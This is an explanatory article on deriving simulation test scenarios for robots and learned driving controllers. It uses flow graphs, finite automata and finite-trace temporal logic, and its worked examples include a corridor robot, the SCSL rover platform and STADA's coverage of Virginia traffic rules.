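# Generating test scenarios for learned and robotic controllers from flow graphs and automata

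## What is a test scenario, and how can a graph or an automaton describe many of them?

Simulation-based testing checks a robot, vehicle or other machine by running its software in a simulated world before running it in the real one. It needs four things. The system under test is the controller, robot or vehicle whose behaviour is being evaluated. The simulator computes everything around that system, including what its cameras and laser sensors would detect. The scenario is the course of events the system encounters in the simulation. The oracle is the procedure that determines whether a run passed or failed.

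An engineer can write test scenarios one at a time, or a program can produce many by varying them, as in fuzzing, which usually uses feedback from earlier runs to guide the variations. A generator can also derive scenarios from an explicit model of what may happen. The model can be a graph that shows what may come next at each point, or a finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states that accepts some sequences of events and rejects the rest. With such a model, a tester can state in advance which situations the tests should cover and check afterwards which ones they missed.

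*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) maps 247 papers on robot testing. Of the 59 that dealt with the test environment, 43 were about simulation and 13 about the real world. Simulated runs are inexpensive, repeatable and harmless when the robot fails, but they are less realistic because friction, sensor noise and human behaviour are hard to compute. In a test case from the paper's running example, a restaurant robot stands in the kitchen with the map loaded (the starting state) and receives a command to drive to Table 3 (the input). It should avoid people and chairs on the way and never exceed 0.8 metres per second (the expected outcome). At the end it should stand within 0.3 metres of the table and report the task complete. The oracle checks those last two items, and everything that happens in the restaurant in the meantime belongs to the scenario.

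### Scenes, scenarios and levels of detail

"Scene" and "scenario" had several competing meanings in automated driving when Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues (2015) defined them in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. A scene is a snapshot of the fixed surroundings, the things that move, the state of every actor, and the relations among them. A scenario is a development over a sequence of scenes, with actions and events linking each scene to the next. Some earlier authors had let a scene last for several seconds, as long as an overtaking manoeuvre took. Ulbrich and colleagues rejected this because it is hard or even impossible to determine exactly when such a manoeuvre ends. The safety standard ISO 21448 has since adopted the terms "scene" and "scenario".

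They also drew all the ways the world can develop from one initial scene as a tree, with scenes as nodes and events as edges. A scenario is a single path through the tree.

A tester cannot write down the whole path beforehand, because the system under test determines part of it. For example, the next scene depends on whether the robot brakes or drives on. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two meanings of "concrete scenario". The first is the complete record that a test produces, a map $C: T \to S$ from moments in time to scenes, which exists only once the run is over. The second is what a test needs to start. It fixes the starting scene and leaves the rest to the models of the actors, including the system under test.

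Scenarios also differ in how much they leave open. "A person is in the corridor, then the door stays closed for two steps" is an abstract scenario because it puts symbolic events in order without giving positions, speeds or times. A logical scenario gives ranges instead of fixed values, such as a person walking at 0 to 1.5 metres per second. In a concrete scenario, every value that the tester controls has a number, so a simulator can run it. Turning an abstract scenario into a concrete one is called concretisation. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* that one class of scenarios usually holds infinitely many concrete ones. Neurohr and colleagues define an abstract scenario more broadly, as any temporal-logic specification of a set of concrete scenarios, so one formula may cover many symbolic sequences.

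### Why count situations and not lines of code

Branch testing is one older way to check whether the tests of ordinary software are thorough. It requires the tests to run every branch of the program at least once. If the code contains "if a person is near, stop", one test must make the condition true and another must make it false. The tester learns about this situation by reading the code.

A learned controller, one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a trained model, has no such line. The program that evaluates a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions, on different numbers, whether the camera shows an empty corridor or a child, so one test image can execute nearly every line of it. *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2024) describes the same obstacle for a testing method that traces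 the terms of a requirement to the places in the program that affect them. In a self-driving car, several neural networks share control of speed, and no particular place in the program corresponds to a violation.

The remaining option is to define thoroughness by the situations the controller meets. This requires a list of situations, or a substitute if the list is too long to write, and a coverage criterion, which is a rule for what the tests must exercise. Robotics research already favours this approach. Chur and colleagues found 47 papers on deriving tests from specified or externally visible behaviour, two on deriving them from the code, and none on branch testing. Learned models cannot fully explain this pattern, because much robot software is ordinary code to which branch testing would apply.

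### Twelve scenarios in one model

For example, a hospital delivery robot enters a corridor that is clear, contains a person or contains a trolley. It then reaches a door that is already open or stays closed for one, two or three steps before opening. Any corridor condition can occur with any door behaviour, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 abstract scenarios. The corridor takes one step and the scenario ends at the step when the door is open, so each scenario has between two and five steps.

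A flow graph is a directed graph whose nodes are stages of a simulation and whose edges are the permitted moves from one stage to the next. The robot's graph has a start node, three corridor nodes, four door nodes and an end node. Its 19 edges lead from the start to each corridor, from each corridor to each door, and from each door to the end. Each path from start to end is one scenario.

A deterministic finite automaton describes the same twelve differently. In the usual definition, given for example in *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020), it consists of a set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$ of events, a transition function $\delta$ that maps a state and an event to exactly one next state, an initial state $q_0$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. The automaton starts in $q_0$ and takes one transition per event. It accepts the sequence if the last transition ends in $F$.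 For the corridor and the door, six states are enough:

| State | Meaning | Permitted events |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | robot at the entrance | clear, person or trolley → $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | at the door, no waiting yet | open → $q_5$; closed → $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | door closed for one step | open → $q_5$; closed → $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | door closed for two steps | open → $q_5$; closed → $q_4$ |
| $q_4$ | door closed for three steps | open → $q_5$ |
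| $q_5$ | door open, run over (accepting) | none |

Any event missing from the table leads to a seventh state, a sink, from which no accepting state is reachable. The sequence "person, closed, open" passes through $q_1$ and $q_2$ to $q_5$, and the automaton accepts it. A fourth "closed" in a row leads to the sink.

All three corridor events lead to the same state $q_1$, because the door behaves the same way whatever was in the corridor. A state needs to record only the parts of the past that affect what can happen next. If "person" ruled out a long wait, because people in the corridor tended to hold the door open, $q_1$ would have to split in two. Merging branches that have the same future also reduces the tree of Ulbrich and colleagues to something small enough to draw.

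The saving grows quickly with length. Five such corridors and doors in a row give a flow graph with 37 nodes but 12⁵, or 248,832, paths. Neurohr and colleagues prove a similar theorem, that a formula of constant size can stand for $2^n$ scenarios of length $n$, while a logical scenario needs a size of the order of $2^n$. But they measure the size of a logical scenario by the number of points in its parameter space, and a few symbols can often describe a huge space, so the theorem probably overstates the saving in effort. If the model also has a loop, such as an arrow from $q_1$ back to itself that lets the door stay closed for any number of steps, a handful of states can describe infinitely many scenarios.

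### A requirement as a formula

The robot's one requirement is that whenever a person is near, the robot is stopped at the next step. Testers write this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, so that a machine can check it. Its formulas refer to a trace, which records, step by step, which basic statements are true. Here the basic statements are "person" (a person is near) and "stopped".

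Linear temporal logic, the most common kind, originally described endless traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the version for traces that end, which suits tests, since every test ends. Four operators do most of the work. At a given step,

- $G\,\varphi$ ("always") is true if $\varphi$ holds at this step and every later one;
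- $F\,\varphi$ ("eventually") is true if $\varphi$ holds at this step or some later one;
- $X\,\varphi$ ("next") is true if $\varphi$ holds at the following step;
- $\varphi\;U\;\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.

The requirement becomes

$$G(\mathit{person} \rightarrow X\,\mathit{stopped}).$$

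The part before the arrow is the precondition, which determines the situations in which the requirement applies at all.

The last step of a run has no step after it, so "next" needs a definition for that case. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines both strong next, which is false at the last step, and weak next, which is true there. Weak next makes more sense for the robot, because under strong next a run that ended with a person near would count as a failure whatever the robot did. The choice makes no difference in the twelve scenarios, because a door step always follows the corridor.

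The formula mentions "stopped", which no scenario fixes. The person and the door come from the model, the robot's motion comes from the robot, and the oracle needs a trace containing both to check the requirement. In eight of the twelve scenarios nobody is near, so the requirement holds trivially. A robot that halts at every closed door but never detects people would still pass three of the other four, because the closed door holds it at exactly the step at which it has to be stopped. Only "person, then open door" exposes the fault, and a tester who tried each corridor once and each door once could easily miss that combination.

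### From the formula to an automaton

Each of De Giacomo and Vardi's finite-trace formulas has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. One way to build this automaton is formula progression, which *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes as rewriting the formula into what remains to be satisfied after a given history. Each different remainder becomes a state of the automaton.

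The robot's automaton is small enough to construct by hand. In the initial state, A, only the requirement itself is outstanding. A step with nobody near leaves the automaton in A. A step with a person near adds the obligation that the robot be stopped at the next step, and moves the automaton to state B. From B, if the robot is still moving at the next step, the requirement is permanently violated and the automaton enters a sink. If the robot is stopped, the automaton returns to A when nobody is near and stays in B when somebody is. A is accepting with either weak or strong next, but B is accepting only with weak next, which is the only difference the dispute about the last step makes to the automaton.

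An automaton of this kind can serve as the oracle. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) uses the term "monitor" for this role in robot planning. The automaton reads the trace step by step, and a run that ends in an accepting state satisfies the formula. A run that enters the sink has violated the formula, so the test can stop there. The robot thus has two automata, one describing what its surroundings may do and one specifying what it must do.

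In the worst case, the number of states the translation produces grows doubly exponentially, roughly as $2^{2^n}$ for a formula of length $n$. Growth is often slower in practice. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites an earlier finding that the smallest deterministic automata for such formulas tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones (in which an event may lead to several states) produced by algorithms that need less computation in theory. It also describes two common routes for the translation. The program Mona starts from a translation into first-order logic, while Spot goes through an automaton for endless traces. Newer tools also avoid building states they do not need. Alon and colleagues note that the top-ranked finite-trace tool in the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, a contest for programs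 that compute controllers from formulas, constructs its automaton piece by piece while it solves the problem.

A scenario model drawn as an automaton cannot always be translated into a formula of this logic. De Giacomo and Vardi show that finite automata can express properties that no formula of this logic can, such as "the trace has an even number of steps".

Some requirements concern runs that never end, for example that a robot always gets back to its charger, however long it works. The standard tool for these is the Büchi automaton, which also has finitely many states but accepts an infinite run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. Formulas can change their meaning when the trace is finite. On an infinite trace, "always eventually charging", $G\,F\,\mathit{charging}$, means that the robot returns to the charger infinitely often, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi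 point out, it means only that the robot is charging at the last step. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates infinite-trace formulas that are already in a certain normal form, in linear time, into a logic whose problems tools can mostly solve with ordinary finite automata.

### Origins and names

Model-based testing, which derives tests from a model instead of from the code, is older than learned controllers. Zheng and colleagues trace one of its earliest forms to Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone operators, where engineers described test data in a simple specification language called AETGSpec. Classically, the model captures all the admissible behaviour of the system under test. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* that this is impractical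 for systems such as a team of rovers salvaging goods from hazardous ground, because a complete model would be too complex, the robots' own decisions make their behaviour hard to predict, and robots drop out or join during the run. Peleska and colleagues instead write a smaller model, called a scenario, for each relevant situation. A scenario can act as an observer, which checks the robots' behaviour, or as a stimulator, which also feeds them inputs.

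The corridor graph models the surroundings, and whether using it counts as model-based testing is partly a matter of taste. Chur and colleagues warn against confusing the behavioural models used in model-based testing with models of the environment, but under the same heading they list work that models a robot's environment with extended finite state machines.

The graphs have no settled name either. "Simulation flow graph" is not a standard term, and authors refer to scheduling graphs, product graphs, relational graphs or simply scenario generators. Peleska and colleagues use an "execution schedule". Putze and colleagues use Traffic Sequence Charts, where each node is a small picture of a traffic situation. Chur and colleagues mention graphs of locations and transitions, annotated with probabilities and events. A node may stand for a stage of the simulation, a place on a map, a condition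 on the traffic, or a pair of states from two models that run side by side, so it helps to check its meaning first.

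## How does a generator turn a flow graph into tests that a simulator can run?

Peleska and colleagues wrote their rover tests in their own language, the SCenario Specification Language (SCSL). An engineer writes small scenarios and states the order in which they may follow one another. The flow graph is a scheduling graph, in which each node is a scenario containing an automaton and each edge leads to a scenario that may come next. A prototype tool platform covers every step from the written scenarios to a running simulation. From the scenarios and their order, it generates simulator inputs, programs that stand in for missing parts of the system, and oracles.

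### What the engineer writes

In the salvage mission, $m$ items lie at a known spot on ground too dangerous for people. A command centre sends out $n$ rovers, more than it needs, because some will probably get stuck, break down or drive into an exclusion zone such as a cliff edge. The first $m$ to arrive each receive an item to load and bring back. If a rover fails on the way, the centre may send a rover that has already returned with its own item to fetch the failed rover's item. The mission succeeds if at least $m$ rovers arrive before one deadline and at least $k$ return with an item before a later deadline.

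The engineer splits this into elementary scenarios: approach, pick up, return, and several for the command centre's side of the exchange. Each scenario has a precondition for starting, one or more temporal formulas, and parameters such as which rover it concerns. It may also have rules of the form "if this condition holds, update that variable", which track information that is awkward to express in pure logic, such as which items still lack a rover.

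The approach scenario starts when a rover reports its initial status, stands near its starting point and has received the command to go. Its main formula, slightly simplified, is

$$F(\mathit{in\ zone} \lor \mathit{stuck} \lor \mathit{faulty} \lor \mathit{new\ command} \lor \mathit{arrived}).$$

The formula is true if the rover eventually arrives or something stops it. A rover that drives off a cliff therefore satisfies the formula, which affects the oracles' verdicts.

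Each scenario also has a "frame", the set of variables that it may change. The approach scenario is an observer because its frame is empty, so if its formula fails, the rover is at fault. The scenario in which the command centre communicates with approaching rovers is a stimulator because its frame contains the command and the destination, which the test platform sets to make the formula true.

Finally, the engineer writes the schedule. Each rover goes through approach, pickup and return in sequence. All the rovers run in parallel, alongside the command centre's scenarios and a monitor for the two deadlines. Each later scenario in a sequence stays passive until the previous one has finished, and then waits for its own precondition to hold.

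### From a scenario to an automaton

The platform first combines a scenario's precondition and formulas into one:

$$\varphi = \mathit{precondition} \land X(\mathit{specification}_1 \land \mathit{specification}_2 \land \dots).$$

This formula is a conjunction, unlike the corridor robot's requirement, which was an implication. On its own, the conjunction would count every trace that starts with a false precondition as a violation. The platform avoids this by staying idle until the precondition holds and only then following the formula.

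Standard translators from temporal logic to automata handle statements that are simply true or false, and know nothing of arithmetic or function calls. So the platform replaces every complex expression with a letter. In the example that Peleska and colleagues give,

$$(x > 0) \land X\big((x = z)\;U\;(x < 100)\big) \quad\text{becomes}\quad a \land X(b\;U\;c).$$

It passes the simplified formula to ltl3ba, which Babiak, Křetínský and colleagues developed from an older translator, LTL2BA (*LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*, 2012). ltl3ba converts the formula into two intermediate kinds of automaton in turn, simplifying at each stage, and then into a Büchi automaton. In their experiments, ltl3ba was usually faster than LTL2BA and produced smaller automata, with fewer states at which the same input allows several continuations. ltl3ba cannot remove all such states. Babiak and colleagues note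 that some formulas, such as $F\,G\,a$ ("from some point on, always $a$"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton.

The platform then replaces the letters with the original expressions. The result is a symbolic automaton, whose transitions carry conditions on variables, called guards, instead of single events. One transition with the guard $x < 100$ replaces a separate transition for every value below 100. The platform also adds the scenario instance's parameter values to every guard, so that rover 3's automaton refers to rover 3's starting point.

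Because the translation replaces each inequality with a letter, it treats $x > 0$ and $x < 100$ as unrelated symbols. If the formula had contained $x > 10$ and $x < 5$, the automaton could have included a transition that requires both, which no number satisfies. Such transitions are harmless as long as a later step discards them, but they enlarge the search.

A rover reads its inputs and updates its outputs once per processing cycle, and in the example one cycle takes 20 observation steps of the test equipment. Under the usual meaning of "next", the rover would have to react one observation step later, possibly before it had read the new input. In SCSL, "next" therefore means "within $2c-1$ steps", where $c$ is the number of steps in the cycle of the slowest component involved. That component may need $c-1$ steps to detect a change and another $c$ to act on it, so the rover has 39 steps to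 react.

### From an automaton to numbers

The scheduling graph has one start node and one or more end nodes, and the generator walks every path between them. It treats two paths as separate tests even if they differ in only one transition. The generator can walk every path only because the graph has no cycles. As *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (2022) points out, a single cycle makes the number of paths infinite.

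The automata inside the nodes are different because every useful Büchi automaton has a loop. Without one, a machine with finitely many states cannot accept an endless run. Peleska and colleagues describe the search inside an automaton as depth-first, following one branch to its end before backing up to try another, and as giving priority to accepting states. In their example, each test ends when it reaches such a state. This stopping rule is weak for requirements such as "always safe", where a single safe step can be enough to reach an accepting state and end the test before it has checked whether the system stays safe.

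Along each path the generator collects the guards and hands them to Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver. Such a solver takes a set of constraints, here on numbers and truth values, and looks for an assignment that satisfies all of them at once. The small example in the paper has a parameter $p = 42$ and two variables, $x$ and $z$, which the test sends to the system under test. There are two ways from the initial state $s_0$ to the accepting state, and so two test cases:

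| Test case | Transition | Guard | Values for $p = 42$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_0$ → accepting state | $z = 1 \land x = p - 25$ | $z = 1$, $x = 17$ |
| 2, first step | $s_0$ → $s_1$ | $z = 0 \land x = p$ | $z = 0$, $x = 42$ |
| 2, second step | $s_1$ → accepting state | $z = p \land x = 1$ | $z = 42$, $x = 1$ |

(The paper's table prints $s_0$ as the origin of the last transition, but this must be a misprint for $s_1$.) The first path requires $x = 42 - 25 = 17$, which leaves the solver no choice. The system under test must pass both test cases to pass the scenario.

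Concretisation is harder when guards are inequalities instead of equations like these, and most guards on a robot's surroundings are inequalities. If a guard requires a person between 0 and 2 metres away, the solver returns one distance, say 1 metre, and the test exercises only that distance. Putze and colleagues, who also use an SMT solver to make abstract traffic scenarios concrete, describe two ways to get more solutions. One adds a blocking clause, a constraint that rules out the solutions already found, so that each call returns a new one until none are left. The other restarts the solver with a different random seed each time, which makes repeats unlikely but not impossible. Neither guarantees variety, because a new solution may be almost the same as an earlier one, such as 1.01 metres instead of 1 metre.

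A second difficulty shows up in test case 2, where $x$ goes from 42 to 1 in one step. This would be fine if $x$ were a voltage that the test equipment sets, but if $x$ were a person's position in metres, the person would have jumped 41 metres. The solver satisfies only the constraints it is given, so somebody has to write down the laws of motion. Peleska and colleagues suggest keeping such laws in reusable libraries of scenarios. RoadLogic, a system for car scenarios presented in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate motion planner instead. A logic program first finds an abstract plan that satisfies the scenario, the motion planner turns the plan into trajectories that a car can drive, and a monitor checks that the resulting simulation still fits the specification. The whole procedure takes minutes.

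The same problem arose in an earlier proposal by two of SCSL's designers, which concerned a train. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, modelled the controller of a driverless freight train as a machine with six states and 28 classes of input. A standard method generated about 600 test cases from the model, none longer than four steps. Together they are guaranteed to expose any deviation from the model, provided that the software branches on the same conditions as the model and has no extra states. But in one test, the train sets off from a standstill far from its destination and is there at the next step. This is a reasonable check of how the software handles a bad position reading, but it makes no sense as a simulated journey. The test also ends while the train is still accelerating.

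Eder and colleagues trace the problem to the order of the search. The method reaches each state by the shortest route, tries every input there and resets, so it often takes transitions meant for emergencies when they are short cuts. A test of a whole journey has to begin and end in states that mean something to the operator, and the generator must search depth-first to find one, as the SCSL generator does. Eder and colleagues also put the laws of motion into the nodes of the scenario tree, and they expect that experts will always have to supply part of the tree by hand, including where a journey may sensibly end.

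### Why the robot's behaviour has to be watched

The solver's test cases contain inputs but no expected outputs. Software tests usually pair an input with the correct output, but a mission with several rovers that make their own decisions can take many acceptable courses. Which one will occur cannot be predicted when the tests are generated, so oracles run alongside the system under test and check its behavior.

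The platform makes each oracle from the same symbolic automaton by translating it into a C++ program, turning every guard into an if-condition. Since an oracle only evaluates conditions on observed values, it needs no solver and runs fast. The automaton may allow several continuations for one input, so the oracle keeps the set of all states the automaton could be in and drops those that have no transition for the current input. If the set becomes empty, no permitted behaviour fits what the rover did, and the oracle reports a violation. An unfulfilled "eventually" requirement never empties the set, because it could still be fulfilled later, so the platform can report that failure only when the test ends.

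The same unpredictability affects the inputs. Suppose a test script written in advance tells rover 2 to load item 1 after 40 seconds. If rover 2 got stuck after 30 seconds, the command is pointless, and the rest of the script probably is too. In a similar case from Eder and colleagues, one test step extends the train's permitted route once the train has stopped. The stopping time depends on the train's speed when it began to brake, so the tester has to observe the standstill before sending the next input. Tests whose environment responds to the system under test during the run are called online tests, or reactive tests.

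SCSL uses both pre-computed inputs and inputs generated during the run. In the rover demonstration, the pre-computed part places the items and exclusion zones before the mission begins. Once the rovers are moving, the simulated command centre calls Z3 at every step with their current status to work out the next commands. Solving constraints during a run takes more computation than evaluating if-conditions, and the solver has to keep up with the robots. But Eder and colleagues point out that online testing also saves time, since it delivers verdicts from the first step, while preparing millions of tests first might take too long to be useful.

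A fixed script also could not handle the rovers because the set of robots changes during the test. When a rover enters an exclusion zone, a scenario deletes it from the list of participants, along with its connections to the command centre. Other scenarios can then check whether it is gone before they refer to it.

### Three rovers and a GPS fault

Peleska and colleagues demonstrate the platform with three rovers and three items on a flat plane. Five seconds into the mission, the test freezes rover 3's GPS position, while the test platform keeps track of the true one. The rover is driving to an item at (5, 7), with an exclusion zone at (5, 4) in between. Its reported position stays at (5, 1), and it drives into the zone. It reports itself dead, and about five seconds later the command centre assigns the item to rover 2. The test requires that at least two rovers survive and that all the items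 are brought home. The run meets both conditions and takes 75 seconds, so the test passes.

The three oracles for rover 3 also pass, although the rover never picked anything up. Peleska and colleagues explain this by noting that the oracles' formulas list entry into an exclusion zone as a permitted ending. This is defensible for a GPS fault, because the test is about whether the team recovers. But the formulas do not mention GPS, so a rover that drove into the zone because of a programming error would pass the same three oracles, and the mission would pass too, with two of the three rovers surviving. A reader can therefore learn very little about the rover's driving from a pass in the log alone.

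A second experiment varied the distance to the items and the arrival deadline. With a 20-second deadline, the rovers passed at distances of 5 and 15 steps and failed at 25. At 15 steps, they failed when the deadline was cut to 10 seconds. These four runs show that the deadline monitor's result changes from pass to fail, as it should, when the distance is long enough or the deadline short enough.

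The platform took between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds to produce each of six oracles and simulations, so an engineer can change a formula and have a new oracle almost at once. These times do not include the walk through the scheduling graph, the step whose running time grows fastest.

In preliminary trials with simple scenarios, the rover also failed to follow a route around an exclusion zone when it was the only one available. Peleska and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach finds errors effectively. It shows that the tests can find a fault nobody had planted, but a simple scenario written by hand might have found the same one. They have not yet compared SCSL with classical model-based testing in effort, scale or faults found, and they know of no comprehensive study comparing them across domains. They plan a comparison on a European standard for railway signalling, and mention mutation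 testing, in which the experimenter plants many small faults in the software and counts how many the tests detect, as a possible measure.

### When there are too many paths

*Towards World Model-based Test Generation in Autonomous Systems* (Andrews, Abdelgawad and Gario, 2015) proposes a test generator for driverless ground vehicles that models the vehicle's surroundings but not the vehicle itself. Earlier methods had mostly described the surroundings as a fixed set of attributes. This paper instead gives each object in the surroundings its own state machine, and the machines influence one another through messages. Its example is a highway entrance ramp with a traffic light, lane markings, a traffic sign, a passenger car and an emergency vehicle, where the car stops when the light turns red.

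They first chose enough short paths through each machine to cross all its transitions, and then combined paths from different machines. For the light, the car and the emergency vehicle this gave $2 \times 5 \times 6 = 60$ combinations. A combination does not yet fix the order of events, however. If its three paths have 3, 2 and 3 nodes, the nodes can interleave in

$$\frac{8!}{3!\,2!\,3!} = 560$$

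ways. For the whole ramp Andrews and colleagues arrived at 241,920 tests. (Their formula gives 82,556 for the paths they list, but neither number is practical.) They then tried a much weaker rule, rendezvous coverage, which concentrates on the points where the machines meet. Its count takes at most one path from each machine in a group and ignores the interleavings. That left 350 tests.

All of these tests were abstract. They did not specify speeds or distances, many of the combinations may be impossible to reach, and no vehicle ran any of them. SCSL improves on this method mainly in the later steps, which turn constraints into numbers and then into a running simulation, but it does not remove the growth in the number of paths.

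Even without concurrent actors, a mission with 20 two-way choices in a row has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 paths. Running them all on one simulator takes about two years at one minute per run, or about two and a half years at the 75 seconds per run of the rover demonstration. A thousand simulators finish the one-minute runs in under 18 hours, but ten more two-way choices multiply the number of paths by 1,024 and bring the time back to about two years. Each scenario along a path may also have several ways through its own automaton, as in the example with $x = 17$, and these multiply the total again.

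A generator can skip paths whose guards contradict one another. If the guards along the first five choices conflict, every path that begins with those choices is infeasible, and a generator that detects the conflict at the fifth choice skips all $2^{15}$ = 32,768 of them. The SCSL generator prunes paths in this way when a scenario's precondition fails. The number of paths skipped depends on how strongly the choices constrain one another. If the choices are independent, as the corridor conditions and door delays were, the generator can't skip any paths this way.

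A generator can also cover only some of the paths. *Employment of Multiple Algorithms for Optimal Path-based Test Selection Strategy* (2018) ranks the usual coverage criteria from visiting every node, the weakest, to taking every path, which it describes as impractical for most software projects. If the branches in the 20-choice mission rejoin after each choice, two paths are enough to cross every edge, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The minimum number is harder to find in less regular graphs. Dwarakanath and Jankiti compute it in *Minimum Number of Test Paths for Prime Path and other Structural Coverage* (2018) by treating the tests as a flow from start to end and finding the smallest flow that meets the criterion. In the worst case, their algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges.

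Going from a million paths to two loses nearly all the combinations. A test set of two paths could easily miss the corridor robot's fault, which appeared only when a person and an open door came together. Prime path coverage, a popular compromise, does not help here. A prime path repeats no node, except that it may end where it started, and is not part of a longer such path. In a graph without cycles, such as a scheduling graph with one start, the prime paths are exactly the complete paths from start to end, so prime path coverage would still require all 1,048,576 of them.

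The tester still has to choose which paths to run. One option, also described in *Employment of Multiple Algorithms*, is to require thorough coverage only in high-priority parts of the graph. Another is to draw paths at random. Eder and colleagues propose a coordinating program that chooses paths during the test campaign. It would start by running a different path on each available machine, track which transitions of the controller's model the runs have exercised, and add a path only if it can reach a transition that is still missing. Their position paper includes no experiment, so it is not yet known how many of the million runs this would avoid.

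## How can scenarios be generated from a written safety requirement?

A written safety requirement narrows the choice of paths, because most runs cannot test it. For example, a rule might require a car overtaking a bicycle to keep a safe distance until it is past. A car that follows the bicycle for the whole run obeys this rule, and so does a car on an empty road, but only runs in which the car overtakes can show whether it keeps a safe distance while doing so.

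Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, write the rule as

$$(\mathit{behind} \land \mathit{safe\ distance} \land F\,\mathit{in\ front}) \rightarrow X(\mathit{safe\ distance}\;U\;\mathit{in\ front}).$$

The precondition requires the car to start behind the bicycle at a safe distance and to be in front of it at some later step. A generator can place a bicycle ahead of the car, but it cannot make the car pass, because that depends on the system under test. The corridor robot's requirement was easier to test in this respect because its precondition was only that a person was near, which the scenario fixed in advance.

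Hand-written scenarios and reconstructions of real crashes can satisfy such a precondition, but only in the few ways that somebody thought of or recorded. Fuzzing produces more variety, but many runs may not satisfy the precondition. Three systems instead derive scenarios from formal descriptions. STADA starts from the requirement, RoadLogic from a description of the manoeuvre, and VIVAS from a model of the surrounding traffic.

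### STADA: splitting a precondition into cases

STADA takes two inputs, the precondition and a node budget, which sets how many vehicles and other entities of each type a scenario may contain. The requirements are written in SceneFlow, a language that combines finite-trace temporal logic with statements about a scene graph. The nodes of a scene graph represent the things in a scene, and its edges represent relations between them, such as "behind" or "in the same lane". SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 rules in Virginia's traffic regulations that apply to an automated car.

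A precondition usually allows many different situations. One of Saha and colleagues' examples is "some vehicle is to the left of the car or behind it, and later a car is ahead of it". A run that starts with a vehicle on the left can satisfy this without testing a vehicle that approaches from behind. STADA therefore replaces each "or" with three mutually exclusive cases: left and not behind, behind and not left, and both. A negated "and" is also equivalent to an "or". For example, "not (too close, in the same lane and behind)" is true in $2^3 - 1 = 7$ ways, since at least one of the three statements must be false.

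STADA builds relational graphs from these cases. The nodes are entities, and each edge carries a relation and the time at which it must hold: at the start, at the next step, eventually, or on one side of an "until". The graph for overtaking a bicycle has an edge for "car behind bicycle" at the start and another for "car in front of bicycle" eventually. To complete a graph, STADA tries every way of assigning the available entities to the relations in a basic statement. With $n$ available entities and $m$ relations there are $2^{nm}$ ways, which is 4,096 for four vehicles and three relations, so the number of nodes has to stay small. STADA then discards contradictory graphs, such as one with a vehicle both ahead of and behind another, and duplicates that differ only in the vehicles' names. The remaining graphs are the abstract scenarios.

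Because the simulator needs exact positions, STADA translates each graph's starting conditions into Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. For example, "near" becomes the requirement that two vehicles be more than 10 and at most 16 metres apart. Scenic then draws a scene that satisfies all the requirements. To choose a destination for each vehicle, STADA draws points within some radius of its start, keeps those that fit the graph, and widens the radius if none fit. It then computes the $k$ shortest routes to the destination and selects a varied subset by repeatedly adding the route with the largest average distance from those already selected.

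STADA runs the scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It can give the system under test a route but can't control its speed or steering. It controls the other vehicles, and at each step it slows those ahead of the system under test and speeds up those behind, in proportion to their distance from it along the road. This keeps the vehicles close together, and most traffic rules apply only when they are. (The printed formula speeds a vehicle up in both cases if both constants are positive, so one sign must be a misprint.) A program converts the run into a sequence of scene graphs, which an evaluator uses to check whether the precondition was true. If it was, the evaluator can also judge whether the car obeyed the rule.

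### What STADA covered

Saha and colleagues measure coverage in three ways. The finest criterion, $cov_1$, counts the configurations that occurred in at least one run. A configuration is one combination of choices for all the "or"s in a precondition. The coarsest criterion, $cov_3$, counts a precondition as covered once any of its configurations has occurred.

The intermediate criterion, $cov_2$, is for preconditions in which several basic statements change their truth value between one moment and a later one. It counts only the configurations in which exactly one statement changes. For example, the rule about following another vehicle applies when the car becomes "too close, in the same lane and behind" from one step to the next. Seven combinations of truth values could precede this change. Four are physically possible, and in three of those only one statement is false. These three matter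 because a fault in handling one statement can stay hidden if the others always change with it. Saha and colleagues compare $cov_2$ to modified condition/decision coverage, a criterion for program code that requires each condition in a decision to affect the outcome on its own.

The STADA experiments tested two learned controllers, Interfuser and Transfuser++, on eight rules from Virginia's driving laws. Both controllers were among the best on CARLA's public leaderboards. The rules gave 20 graphs. STADA made two scenes for each graph and two sets of routes for each scene, for a total of 80 runs per controller. Two baselines placed vehicles at random, one using as many vehicles as STADA and the other ten times as many. A third, ScenicNL, used a language model to translate a written description of each scenario into Scenic. The table gives the number of items each method covered, with a range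 where the two controllers differed.

| Method | $cov_1$ (of 15) | $cov_2$ (of 13) | $cov_3$ (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Random, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Random, same number of vehicles | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| ScenicNL | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |

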